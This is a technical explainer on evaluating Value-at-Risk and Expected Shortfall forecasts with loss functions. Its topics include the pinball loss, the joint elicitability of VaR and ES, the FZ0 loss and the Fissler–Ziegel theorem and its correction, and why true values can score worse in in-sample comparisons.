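# Scoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts: Joint Losses, In-Sample Comparisons and Why the True Values Can Rank Low

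## VaR, Expected Shortfall and what a loss function measures

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) are the two most common measures of how badly a financial position could do. VaR is the return that separates the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5% of days, from the rest, and ES is the average return on those worst days. Both describe a distribution of returns, but each day produces only one return, so nobody can observe them, even afterwards. Analysts therefore compare forecasts of VaR and ES with a loss function, which gives each forecast a penalty based on the return that followed. The forecast with the lower average penalty ranks higher. Statisticians choose these functions so that the true VaR and ES have the lowest expected penalty.

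In a simulation, the analyst knows the true values and can score them alongside the estimates, but the true values do not always score best. Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2025), in *A high-frequency approach to Realized Risk Measures*, simulated ten years of normally distributed returns and scored the true 5% VaR and several estimates of it. The true VaR had an average loss of 1.276 (in thousandths), while one of the estimates had a lower loss of 1.146. They used the standard loss function for VaR, which has its lowest expected value at the true VaR. Explaining how an estimate can still score better requires some care about what VaR and ES are and what a loss function guarantees.

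### Returns, levels and the two risk measures

A return is the change in an asset's value over a period, usually a day here, as a share of its starting value. Gatta and colleagues use the difference in log price between the market's open and close, which is almost the same number for small moves. Gains are positive and falls in value are negative. The level, α, is the tail probability, which is 5%, 2.5% or 1%.

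VaR at level α, written q, is the α-quantile of the return distribution, the smallest number x such that a return at or below x has probability at least α. ES, written e, is the mean return in the worst α share of outcomes. Both are normally negative, and ES never lies above VaR. Many texts flip the sign and report both as positive amounts. Banking rules quote a confidence level instead of the tail probability, so their 97.5% corresponds to α = 2.5% here.

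For a normal return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both measures have a closed form. Write z for the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density. Then

VaR = μ + σz and ES = μ − σφ(z)/α.

At 5%, z is −1.645 and the density there is 0.1031. Dividing 0.1031 by 0.05 gives 2.063, so the standard normal has a VaR of −1.645 and an ES of −2.063. This pair is the running example in what follows. The other two common levels give:

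| Level α | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.645 | −2.063 |
| 2.5% | −1.960 | −2.338 |
| 1% | −2.326 | −2.665 |

The phrase "worst α share" needs a more exact definition when a single outcome has a large probability. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, define ES as the average of VaR over all levels between 0 and α. For a continuous distribution such as the normal, this equals the more familiar definition of ES, the mean of the returns at or below VaR. For a loan that either pays or defaults, the two definitions can give very different values, as the next example shows.

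### Why ES matters

One of the two reasons Gatta and colleagues give to prefer ES is that it depends on the whole tail. If the worst 1% of returns became ten times worse, ES would change but the 5% VaR would not.

The other reason is that ES is subadditive: the risk of a combined portfolio is never larger than the sum of the risks of its parts. VaR lacks this property. Take a loan that returns −100 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise. Default is rarer than 5%, so the 5% VaR of the loan is 0. Now hold two such loans that default independently. The chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and the VaR of the pair is −100. Judged by VaR, two riskless positions have combined into a risky one. ES behaves better. The worst 5% of outcomes for one loan consists of the 4% where it defaults and another 1% where it does not, which gives an ES of −80. Two loans held separately therefore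 add up to −160, while the ES of the pair is −103.2. (The mean of the returns at or below VaR would be −4 for the single loan, since every outcome lies at or below 0. Hence the more careful definition.)

The Basel rules, the international capital standards for banks, have also moved from VaR to ES. They long relied on VaR at 99% confidence. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists the shift among the main features of the revised framework, and the current BIS rule text requires ES at 97.5%. For normal returns the two measures are almost equal at these levels, and the table above gives −2.326 for VaR at 1% and −2.338 for ES at 2.5%. The difference is larger when the tails are fatter. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the figures are −3.75 and −3.99. The Basel Committee, which sets the standards,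 reported that the revised market-risk rules were in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025.

### Expected loss and average loss

From here on, "loss" means a penalty on a forecast, and money lost appears as a negative return. A loss is a function S(x, y) of a forecast x and an outcome y, and lower values are better. The simplest case is squared error, (x − y)², for forecasts of the mean.

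The expected loss of a forecast x is E[S(x, Y)], the mean of the loss S when the outcome Y follows the true distribution. The average loss is the mean of S over the days observed. Suppose returns are standard normal, so that the true mean is 0. The expected squared error of a forecast x is then 1 + x², which is 1 for the true mean and 1.16 for a forecast of 0.4. Suppose also that the returns on five days are 1.2, −0.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4. Over those days the average squared error is 0.516 for the true mean and 0.356 for the forecast of 0.4, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has made a mistake.

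A loss function is consistent for a target, such as the mean or a quantile, if the true value of the target minimizes expected loss, whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when returns have finite variance. A function that gave every forecast a loss of zero would be consistent for any target but strictly consistent for none, so it would be useless for comparing forecasts.

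Tables of results, however, show average loss. If a forecast is fixed before the outcomes arrive, its average loss normally approaches its expected loss as the days accumulate, and over a long enough record the true value will have a lower average loss than any fixed rival. This does not apply to the forecast of 0.4, which was calculated from the outcomes as the mean of the five returns.

A target is elicitable if a single loss function is strictly consistent for it across every distribution under consideration. A function that penalises distance from the true ES would not help with real returns, because the analyst would already need to know the true ES. The mean is elicitable, and so are quantiles, including VaR, provided they are unique. ES is not elicitable on its own, but Fissler and colleagues give losses that are strictly consistent for VaR and ES as a pair.

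A loss that does not match the target can rank the true value low even with unlimited data. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) simulated a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true conditional mean, while the "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the lowest loss, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist had the lowest loss, at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician.

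This result has little to do with chance. The statistician correctly reported the mean, but expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this skewed distribution is less than half the mean. A forecaster who knew the process and reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86, well below those of the other three. Whenever the true values rank low, a mismatch between the loss function and the quantity being forecast is worth ruling out first. It can be ruled out for Gatta and colleagues' VaR result, because the pinball loss they used is strictly consistent for a quantile.

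### Information sets, in-sample and out-of-sample

The true VaR depends on the forecaster's information set, which is everything known at the time of the forecast or estimate, so two forecasters can report different VaRs and both be right. In an example from Fissler and colleagues, each day's return is normal with variance 1 and a mean, μ, that varies from day to day as a standard normal variable. A forecaster who sees μ in advance should report a 5% VaR of μ − 1.645, which is −0.645 on a day when μ is 1. A forecaster who does not see μ faces a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and should report −2.326 every day.

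The informed forecaster still does better, however. If the two forecast the mean and squared error is the loss, the informed forecaster has an expected loss of 1 and the uninformed one an expected loss of 2. Fissler and colleagues cite a general result by Holzmann and Eulert that, under a consistent loss, a correct forecast from a larger information set has an expected loss no higher than a correct forecast from a smaller one. A forecast can therefore beat the "true" value if it uses more information than was used to define that value.

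In-sample scoring uses the same data that produced the estimate, and out-of-sample scoring uses other data. The forecast of 0.4 above had an in-sample loss of 0.356, but its expected loss on new days is 1.16. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, attribute the general problem to the dependence between a fitted model and the data used to judge it, and they recommend comparing models on an independent test set. For a time series, they suggest splitting by date so that all the training data are older than the test data. Someone who tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best can reintroduce the dependence, because they have in effect used that set for fitting.

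The estimates in Gatta and colleagues' simulation were in-sample in a particularly strong sense, because each day's estimate came from the intraday returns that add up to the return used to score it.

### Fitting, ranking and testing

Much of the confusion about low losses comes from running together three tasks that can all involve the same forecasts and the same returns.

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, often by minimising an average loss over past data. The loss is used here only to choose the parameters, so a low final value shows that the minimisation worked. If the true parameters were among the candidates, the fitted ones must score at least as well on the same data.

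Ranking means deciding which of two forecasts is better. The analyst estimates the difference in their expected loss from the difference in their average loss on data that neither forecast has used. Elicitability is essential for this task because, without a strictly consistent loss, the true values are not guaranteed to rank first even with unlimited data. A ranking is also only relative, so the better of two forecasts may still be poor.

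Testing checks whether one set of forecasts has the properties that correct forecasts must have. For a 5% VaR, the obvious check is whether about 5% of returns fall at or below it. Testing requires no rival forecast, and, as Fissler and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper, elicitability is not relevant to it. In finance, "backtesting" confusingly refers to both testing and ranking.

In the example with the varying mean, the constant forecast of −2.326 and the informed forecast of μ − 1.645 both have an exceedance (a return at or below the VaR forecast) on 5% of days in the long run. Counting exceedances therefore cannot separate them, but comparing expected losses can. When Fissler and colleagues ran this example with 250 days of data and 10,000 repetitions, the traditional tests tended to accept a bank's uninformed model even where a better-informed standard model was available. They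 attribute this to the tests checking a forecast only against the information used to make it. This does not seem to me a fault in the tests, because they are meant to check whether a forecast is correct, and the uninformed forecast is correct.

The true value is known in a simulation but not in real data, so the analyst can also measure how far each estimate lies from it, without using the outcomes. In Gatta and colleagues' results, the method that scored 1.146 missed the true VaR by 4.0 thousandths (root mean squared error), while a competing method missed it by only 2.5 thousandths despite a higher average loss of 1.269.

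## Scoring a quantile forecast with the pinball loss

The standard loss for a VaR forecast is the pinball loss. For a forecast q, a return y and a level α, it is

S(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the return is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. On an exceedance, the loss is 1 − α times the distance between forecast and return. On any other day it is α times that distance. At 5% the two weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the same distance costs 19 times as much on an exceedance.

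If the forecast is −1.645, the true 5% VaR of a standard normal, a return of 0.5 lies 2.145 above it and gives a pinball loss of 0.05 × 2.145 ≈ 0.107. A return of −2.0 lies 0.355 below the forecast and gives a loss of 0.95 × 0.355 ≈ 0.337. The table adds a few more returns and a more cautious forecast of −1.80.

| Return | Loss of −1.645 | Loss of −1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| −1.0 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
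| −1.7 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| −2.0 | 0.337 | 0.190 |
| −3.0 | 1.287 | 1.140 |

The cautious forecast's loss is 0.008 higher on every ordinary day and 0.147 lower on every day with a return at or below −1.80. Whether its average loss is lower depends on how often such days occur.

The pinball loss is also known as the tick loss or the asymmetric piecewise linear loss. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, fits a model for a quantile by minimising the average pinball loss.

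### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose an analyst raises the forecast q by a tiny amount h. Write F(q) for the probability of a return at or below q. With that probability the loss rises by (1 − α)h, and otherwise it falls by αh. The expected change is

h[(1 − α)F(q) − α(1 − F(q))] = h[F(q) − α].

The slope of the expected loss is therefore F(q) − α. It is negative when the forecast q is below the true quantile, zero at the true quantile and positive above it. This holds for any shape of distribution, so the same loss works for normal, skewed and fat-tailed returns.

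Adding up the slopes gives the excess loss of a wrong forecast x, meaning the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the true quantile q:

excess loss = ∫ (F(t) − α) dt, taken from q to x.

When x lies below q, the integrand is negative but the integral runs backwards, so the result is positive. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove a version that also covers distributions in which single outcomes have positive probability. The loan from the previous section is such a case, with a 4% chance of returning −100 and a 5% VaR of 0. For forecasts between −100 and 0, F(t) is 4%, one percentage point below the 5% level, so each unit of excess caution adds only 0.01 to the excess loss, and a forecast of −10 has an excess loss of 0.1. Above 0, F(t) is 1 and each unit adds 0.95.

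The expected pinball loss is finite only if returns have a finite mean. When the tails are too heavy for that, subtracting from each loss the loss that a forecast of zero would have had on the same return makes the expectation finite. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) uses this adjustment. The quantile still minimises the expected loss, and the difference in loss between any two forecasts stays the same.

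### How much a wrong forecast costs

For standard normal returns, the expected loss of a forecast x is x(F(x) − α) + φ(x), where φ is the normal density. At the true 5% VaR the first term is zero, so the expected loss is 0.1031.

| Forecast | Share of days with an exceedance | Expected loss | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | 15.9% | 0.1333 | 29% |
| −1.500 | 6.7% | 0.1043 | 1.1% |
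| −1.645 | 5.0% | 0.1031 | 0 |
| −1.800 | 3.6% | 0.1043 | 1.1% |
| −2.063 | 2.0% | 0.1103 | 7.0% |
| −2.326 | 1.0% | 0.1197 | 16% |

The expected loss curve is very flat around its minimum. A bank that reports −1.50 will see nearly twice as many exceedances as one that reports −1.80, yet the two forecasts have the same expected loss to four decimals, only about 1% above that of the true quantile. Near the true quantile q, the excess loss of a forecast x is roughly half the density at q times the squared error, or 0.052(x − q)² in this example.

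Such small differences are hard to detect in data. The expected loss is 0.0011 a day higher for a forecast of −1.80 than for the true VaR of −1.645, but the daily difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.030. Averaged over 250 independent days, the difference has a standard error of 0.0019, which is larger than its expected value. Over a single year, the true VaR will often have a higher average loss than −1.80 by chance alone. Because a moderate error raises the expected loss so little, an estimate needs only a small advantage from another source, such as having been fitted to the returns used to score it, to have a lower average loss than the true VaR.

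The same relation also works in reverse, since a forecast with a small excess loss cannot be very far from the quantile. Steinwart and Christmann prove this for returns between −1 and 1. Suppose that, for every length s up to some limit a, the interval of length s on either side of the quantile has a probability of at least b·s. Then, for any forecast x between −1 and 1,

|x − q| ≤ 2√(excess loss / (a·b)).

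For returns spread evenly between −1 and 1, the 5% VaR is −0.9, and the condition holds with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. A forecast of −0.8 has an excess loss of 0.0025. The inequality puts this forecast within 0.45 of the quantile, although the actual distance is 0.1. The bound is loose here because a·b can never exceed the probability below the quantile, which is only 5%. The bound is more useful for its square-root rate, which holds whenever returns are reasonably dense around the quantile. If a single outcome at the quantile has enough probability, the distance shrinks in proportion to the excess loss itself. If returns thin out near the quantile, the guarantee is weaker than a square root.

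For forecasts that change daily, the theorem bounds an average distance, which is the root mean squared distance if a·b stays above some positive floor on all days. In the same case, Steinwart and Christmann also bound the mean squared difference between the forecast's loss and the quantile's loss by 4/(a·b) times the excess loss. They describe the bounded range of returns as crucial to their results, so the inequalities do not cover the normal distribution, although the integral formula for the excess loss does.

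### The minimum loss and Expected Shortfall

Even a perfect VaR forecast has a positive expected loss, and its size depends on ES. Multiplying out the formula for the pinball loss and taking expectations gives

q(F(q) − α) − E[Y·1{Y ≤ q}] + α·E[Y].

At the true quantile of a continuous distribution, F(q) equals α and the first term disappears. The middle expectation adds up the returns in the worst α share of outcomes, weighted by probability, so it equals α times ES. Hence

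minimum expected pinball loss = α(mean − ES).

For the standard normal at 5% this is 0.05 × 2.063, or 0.1031, as in the table. The identity also holds for the loan, under the more careful definition of ES. The loan's mean is −4 and its ES is −80, so the minimum should be 0.05 × 76, or 3.8. Direct calculation gives the same value, since a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.95 × 100 in the 4% of cases where the loan defaults, and no loss otherwise.

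Statisticians call the lowest achievable expected loss the Bayes risk. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, prove that a target and the Bayes risk of its loss can be scored together even where the Bayes risk cannot be scored alone, and they note that the joint loss for VaR and ES is a special case. A rescaled loss makes the link to ES more direct. *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021) uses 1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/α − q, which is the pinball loss divided by α, with the return y then subtracted. Its minimum expected value is ES with the sign reversed. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who call ES conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), based a portfolio optimisation method on this kind of minimisation. Their later "quantile quadrangle", which *Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications* (2026) reviews, connects that method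 with quantile regression.

The size of an average pinball loss depends mostly on how risky the asset is. Doubling every return doubles the loss of the true VaR, so losses are comparable only between forecasts for the same returns.

The identity also helps interpret the simulation by Gatta and colleagues. Dividing the true VaR's average loss of 1.276 thousandths by 0.1031 gives an average daily standard deviation of about 1.24%, which is plausible for a stock. At that volatility, an estimate with a root mean squared error of 4.0 thousandths should have a loss of roughly 1.34 thousandths if its errors are unrelated to the day's return and volatility is fairly steady. The estimate with that error had a loss of 1.146 thousandths, about 10% lower than the true VaR's. A flat minimum can explain why a poor estimate has a slightly higher loss than the true VaR, but not why it has a lower one.

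### The other consistent losses for a quantile

The pinball loss belongs to a larger family. Take any increasing function G and replace the forecast and the return by their transformed values:

S(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − α)(G(q) − G(y)).

Choosing G(x) = x gives the pinball loss. Every loss in this family is consistent for the α-quantile, and under mild smoothness conditions no other loss is, apart from trivial changes such as adding a term that depends only on the return. Gneiting credits this characterisation to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000). Strict consistency requires G to be strictly increasing and G(Y) to have a finite mean, so a bounded, strictly increasing G works even for returns without a finite mean.

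For a smooth G, the slope of the expected loss is G′(q)(F(q) − α), as Fissler and colleagues explain in their 2023 guide. Because G′(q) is positive, the choice of G affects how steep the curve is at each point but doesn't move its minimum.

G changes the weight on different parts of the return scale. With G(x) = x³ and a forecast of −1.645, a return of −2 gives a loss of 3.4 and a return of −3 gives a loss of 21.4. The second loss is more than six times the first, compared with less than four times under the pinball loss.

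*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes these weights exactly, starting from an elementary loss for a single threshold θ. This loss is 1 − α if the forecast is above θ but the return is not, α if the return is above θ but the forecast is not, and 0 otherwise. With θ = −2 and α = 5%, failing to foresee a fall to −2 or lower gives a loss of 0.95, and a false alarm gives 0.05. Every loss in the family is a sum of these elementary losses over all thresholds, weighted by G′(θ), and the pinball loss weights all thresholds equally. Because the weights differ, losses in the family can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, though the true quantile minimizes the expected loss under all of them.

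### Criteria with their minimum in the wrong place

A sensible-looking criterion outside this family can favour a bad forecast. One example is the squared distance between the VaR forecast and the return. As before, its expected value for standard normal returns is 1 + q².

| Forecast of the 5% VaR | Share of days with an exceedance | Expected squared distance | Expected pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
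| −1.645 (true) | 5% | 3.71 | 0.103 |
| −1.000 | 16% | 2.00 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.399 |

Squared distance ranks the three forecasts in the reverse of the correct order. It puts the mean return first, although returns fall below the mean on about half of days and should fall below a 5% VaR on only 5%. Summing squared distances only on exceedance days also fails, because a forecast so low that no return ever reaches it gets a perfect score of zero.

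Using the correct formula with the wrong level also gives the wrong forecast the lowest expected loss. If a program sets α = 0.95 for 95% confidence while returns keep their usual sign, the true VaR of −1.645 has an expected loss of 1.58, and the lowest loss is at +1.645. Scoring a 5% VaR with α = 1% is a harder mistake to notice, because the lowest loss is then at −2.326, which looks like a reasonable if cautious forecast.

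### Quantile losses and scoring rules for whole distributions

Many forecasters produce an entire distribution of returns and read the VaR off it. A scoring rule is a function that scores such a distribution against the outcome. It is proper if no distribution has a lower expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher one. Readers of published results have to check the sign, because some authors reverse it so that higher scores are better. They also have to check the terminology, because Gneiting notes that several earlier papers used "proper scoring rule" to mean a consistent loss for a quantile.

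Gneiting proves that any consistent loss becomes a proper scoring rule when it is used to score the target value computed from the forecast distribution (Theorem 2.4 in the preprint, Theorem 3 in the 2011 journal version). For VaR, this means computing the 5% quantile of the forecast distribution and applying the pinball loss to it. The true distribution has the true quantile, so no other distribution can have a lower expected score.

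Other forecast distributions can have the same expected score as the true one, however. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that rules built this way are typically proper but not strictly proper, because they use only a summary of the distribution.

Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 removes the ties. Twice this average is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a popular rule that is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this equality. An intermediate option is the interval score, which *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) defines as the sum of the pinball losses at two levels, such as 2.5% and 97.5%.

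The CRPS is a poor substitute for a VaR loss because it evaluates the whole distribution. When the forecast is the true normal distribution, quantile levels below 5% contribute only 1% of the expected CRPS. A model with a badly wrong lower tail can therefore score better on CRPS than another model if it fits the middle of the distribution slightly better.

The pinball loss at 5% has the opposite limitation, since it ignores everything about the forecast distribution except its 5% VaR. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled down so that its 5% VaR is −1.645, has the same VaR as the standard normal. Its ES is −2.47, compared with −2.06 for the normal. The pinball loss at 5% gives the two forecasts identical scores on every return, even though the average loss on the worst 5% of days is 20% larger under the t forecast.

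## Scoring Expected Shortfall together with VaR

The t forecast has the same 5% VaR as the normal forecast but a lower ES, so a loss must depend on ES to distinguish them. Such a loss has to score ES together with VaR, because ES is not elicitable on its own.

### Why no loss works for ES alone

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two distributions a return comes from. The expected loss of any forecast is then the average of its expected losses under the two distributions. If both distributions have the same ES and some loss is strictly consistent for ES, the shared value has the lowest expected loss under each distribution, and therefore under the mixture. The mixture must then have that same ES.

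This fails for ES. At α = 10%, an asset that returns −2 for certain has an ES of −2. An asset that returns −4 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise also has an ES of −2, because its worst 10% of outcomes is half −4 and half 0. The equal mixture of the two returns −4 with probability 2.5%, −2 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 47.5%. Its worst 10% is 2.5% at −4 and 7.5% at −2, with no zeros, so its ES is −2.5. A strictly consistent loss would have to give −2 a lower expected loss than −2.5 under both parts and a higher one under their mixture, which is impossible.

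Osband showed in 1985 that every elicitable target must pass this mixture test (recounted in Fissler and Ziegel, 2020, *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*). Statisticians call the condition "convex level sets". Weber (2006) and Gneiting (2011) showed that ES fails it.

The two assets are artificial, but the argument also works with continuous returns if each outcome is spread into a narrow bell curve and one distribution is shifted slightly to keep the two ES values equal. The argument does depend on the range of distributions that the loss must handle. If every return were normal with mean zero, the 5% ES would always be −2.063 times the standard deviation, so a loss for the variance would also work for ES. But that loss would be testing the variance, and it would be wrong for ES if the tails were not normal.

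### What the VaR forecast adds

VaR and ES are linked by the function

M(q) = −q + E[(q − Y)⁺]/α,

where (q − Y)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls below q, or 0 if it does not. This is the expected value of the rescaled pinball loss from the previous section, so its minimum is −ES, at the true VaR.

For a fixed q, M(q) is an expectation, so its value for an equal mixture is the average of its values for the two parts. If the parts have the same VaR, a single q minimises M for both parts and the mixture, and the mixture's ES is the average of their ES values. If the VaRs differ, as in the counterexample, where they are −2 and 0, no single q minimises M for both parts, and the mixture's ES is lower than that average. When distributions have the same VaR and the same ES, any mixture of them also has those values, so the pair passes Osband's test.

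If everyone knew the true VaR, squared error would be enough to score ES. At the true VaR q, ES is the mean of the adjusted return q − (q − Y)⁺/α, and squared error is strictly consistent for a mean. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (Du, Escanciano and Pei, 2026) compares ES models this way, using the same estimated VaR for all of them. The method fails when forecasters supply their own VaR. Someone who reports −50 for both measures, far below any possible return, makes the adjusted return equal to −50 every day and gets the lowest possible loss, zero.

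### FZ0 and the two-step proof

A joint loss must therefore also penalise a wrong VaR. The most used one is FZ0, which Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, proposed:

FZ0(q, e, y) = 1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/(α(−e)) + q/e + log(−e) − 1.

The logarithm is natural, and e must be negative. For a fixed pair of forecasts, the expected loss is

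M(q)/(−e) + log(−e) − 1.

The proof that the true pair minimises this takes two steps, and it assumes that the true ES is negative.

The first step is to find the best e for a fixed q. With s = −e, the slope of M(q)/s + log s is (s − M(q))/s², which is negative when s is below M(q) and positive when s is above it. The best ES forecast is therefore −M(q), which gives an expected loss of log M(q).

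Since the logarithm rises with M(q), the best q minimises M and is therefore the true VaR. There, M equals −ES, so the best e is the true ES. If the α-quantile is unique, every other pair has a higher expected loss.

The table applies this to standard normal returns at 5%. Its last column keeps the ES forecast at its true value of −2.063.

| VaR forecast | Best ES forecast for that VaR | Expected FZ0 with the best ES | Expected FZ0 with the true ES |
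|---|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | −2.666 | 0.981 | 1.017 |
| −1.645 (true) | −2.063 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| −1.800 | −2.086 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| −2.326 | −2.394 | 0.873 | 0.885 |

For any given e, only M(q) depends on q, so the best VaR forecast is always the true one. The best ES forecast, however, depends on the VaR forecast that accompanies it. If that VaR forecast is wrong in either direction, the ES forecast with the lowest expected loss is below the true ES. With a VaR forecast of −1.000, for example, correcting the ES forecast from −2.666 to the true −2.063 raises the expected loss from 0.981 to 1.017. The average joint loss therefore shows which of two models has the more accurate ES forecast only if their VaR forecasts are the same or very close.

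Near the true VaR and ES, an error in the ES forecast raises the expected loss by about half the square of the relative error. A 10% error adds about 0.005, and somewhat more if the forecast understates the risk.

### An ordinary day and an exceedance day

If the return is 0.5 and the forecasts are the true normal values of −1.645 for VaR and −2.063 for ES, there is no exceedance, so the first term of FZ0 is zero. The second term is 1.645/2.063, or 0.797, and the third is the logarithm of 2.063, or 0.724. Subtracting 1 from their sum gives a loss of 0.521.

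If the return is −3.0, the first term is 1.355/(0.05 × 2.063), or 13.14, and the loss rises to 13.66. The table shows the same calculation for the t forecast.

| Return | FZ0, normal forecast (−1.645, −2.063) | FZ0, t forecast (−1.645, −2.47) | Pinball loss of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.570 | 0.107 |
| −1.0 | 0.521 | 0.570 | 0.032 |
| −2.0 | 3.96 | 3.45 | 0.337 |
| −3.0 | 13.66 | 11.54 | 1.287 |

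Unlike the pinball loss, FZ0 does not depend on the size of the return on a day without a VaR exceedance. On each of those days, the t forecast's loss is 0.049 higher than the normal forecast's, but when the return is −3.0 it is 2.12 lower. If returns are normal, large exceedances are too rare to offset the higher loss on other days, and the t forecast's expected loss is 0.015 higher. If returns follow the t distribution, the normal forecast's expected loss is 0.017 higher.

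A return of −3.0 therefore offsets about 43 ordinary days in this comparison. A worse crash would offset more, because each further point of decline adds 9.7 to the loss of the normal forecast but only 8.1 to that of the t forecast. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that, under every joint loss in the class described below, the difference in loss contains a term proportional to the return when the return falls below both VaR forecasts and the ES forecasts differ. If the ES forecasts are equal, the difference in FZ0 is the difference in pinball loss divided by α(−e).

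### The Fissler–Ziegel theorem

*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015; journal version 2016) introduced the class of losses that includes FZ0. Statisticians already knew that a target that is not elicitable alone can be elicitable as part of a pair. For example, the variance can be scored together with the mean, because the two carry the same information as the means of Y and Y², which are both elicitable. ES and VaR do not reduce to separately elicitable parts in this way, and Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that no target of this kind could be scored. The paper refuted the conjecture by proving that ES and VaR can be scored together.

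The class has the form

S(q, e, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − α)G₁(q) − 1{y ≤ q}G₁(y) + G₂(e)[e − q + 1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/α] − H(e) + a(y),

where G₂ is the derivative of H and a(y) is any term that depends only on the return. The terms in G₁ are a quantile loss from the family in the previous section, again apart from a term in the return. The square bracket has expected value e + M(q). Choosing G₁ = 0, G₂(e) = −1/e and H(e) = −log(−e) gives FZ0.

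Fissler and Ziegel proved that such a loss is strictly consistent for VaR and ES if G₁ is increasing or constant and H is strictly increasing and strictly convex. The condition on H means that G₂ is positive and strictly increasing. The result covers forecasts with e ≤ q and distributions with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile, provided the expectations in the formula exist.

The two-step proof also works for a smooth G₂. With q fixed, the slope of the expected loss in e is G₂′(e)(e + M(q)). Because G₂ is increasing, the best e is again −M(q). Substituting this e leaves a quantile loss plus −H(−M(q)). The second part rises with M(q) because H is increasing, so both parts are lowest at the true VaR.

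They also proved a converse: every strictly consistent loss for the pair has this form almost everywhere. The converse needs stronger assumptions, including continuous densities, a sufficiently rich set of distributions and a loss whose expected value is smooth. Under those assumptions, H must be strictly convex, and G₁(q) + qG₂(e)/α must be strictly increasing in q for each e. G₁ can therefore decrease, as long as qG₂(e)/α increases by more.

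A joint loss therefore cannot be the sum of a loss for VaR and a separate loss for ES, because the second part would score ES alone. Osband had stated that a loss for any target that includes a quantile must be such a sum, but Fissler and Ziegel point out that VaR and ES are a counterexample.

The theorem also covers weighted averages of ES at several levels, which are elicitable together with the VaR at each of those levels. Range Value-at-Risk, the average of VaR between two levels, is not elicitable alone or with the VaR at only one of the two levels, but Fissler and Ziegel (2020) prove that it is elicitable together with the VaR at both.

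### The published correction

The general version of the theorem contained an error. It allowed any convex set of permitted forecasts, but its proof relied on G₁(q) + qG₂(e)/α increasing over a range that could extend outside that set. *Supplement to "Erratum"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) gives a counterexample at α = 5%, with H(e) = exp(e), G₁(q) = 20exp(−q), and forecasts restricted to q ≥ 0 and e between −q and q. If the return is always 0, VaR and ES are both 0, and forecasting these true values gives a loss of −2. Forecasting a VaR of 2 and an ES of −1.8 gives a lower loss of −11.61.

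The correction adds a condition on the set of permitted forecasts. The sets that matter in practice all satisfy it: all pairs with e ≤ q, the same pairs restricted to negative values, and all pairs with a negative e and any q. The result for VaR and ES therefore stands as stated above. The correction also closes two technical gaps in the argument behind the converse. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) had already described these gaps in detail.

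### Acerbi and Székely's earlier candidate

Acerbi and Székely had proposed a joint loss in 2014, before the theorem. With returns and risk measures in the signs used here, it is

α(e²/2 + Wq²/2 − qe) + 1{y ≤ q}[e(q − y) + W(y² − q²)/2],

where W is a number that the analyst chooses. They required ES to be greater than W times VaR for every distribution under consideration. When both measures are negative, this means that the ratio of ES to VaR must stay below W. At 5% the ratio is 1.25 for a normal distribution with mean zero and 1.50 for a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so W = 1.3 is large enough for the first but not for the second.

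The slope of the expected loss in q is (F(q) − α)(e − Wq). If the restriction fails, so that e is below Wq, the slope has the wrong sign and the true VaR becomes a local maximum of the expected loss. A larger W makes this less likely but gives more weight to the VaR part of the loss.

Acerbi and Székely had shown only that the true pair is a local minimum, and in July 2015 Fissler and colleagues noted that nobody had formally proved strict consistency. Later that year Fissler and Ziegel derived it from their theorem, with G₁(q) = −Wq²/2 and H(e) = αe²/2. The restriction arises because G₂(e) = αe is negative for a negative ES, so G₁ must compensate. The result still holds after the 2019 correction for W above 1, the relevant range when VaR and ES are negative. Unlike FZ0, the loss also requires a finite second moment in the lower tail.

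### The asymmetric Laplace loss and the mean return

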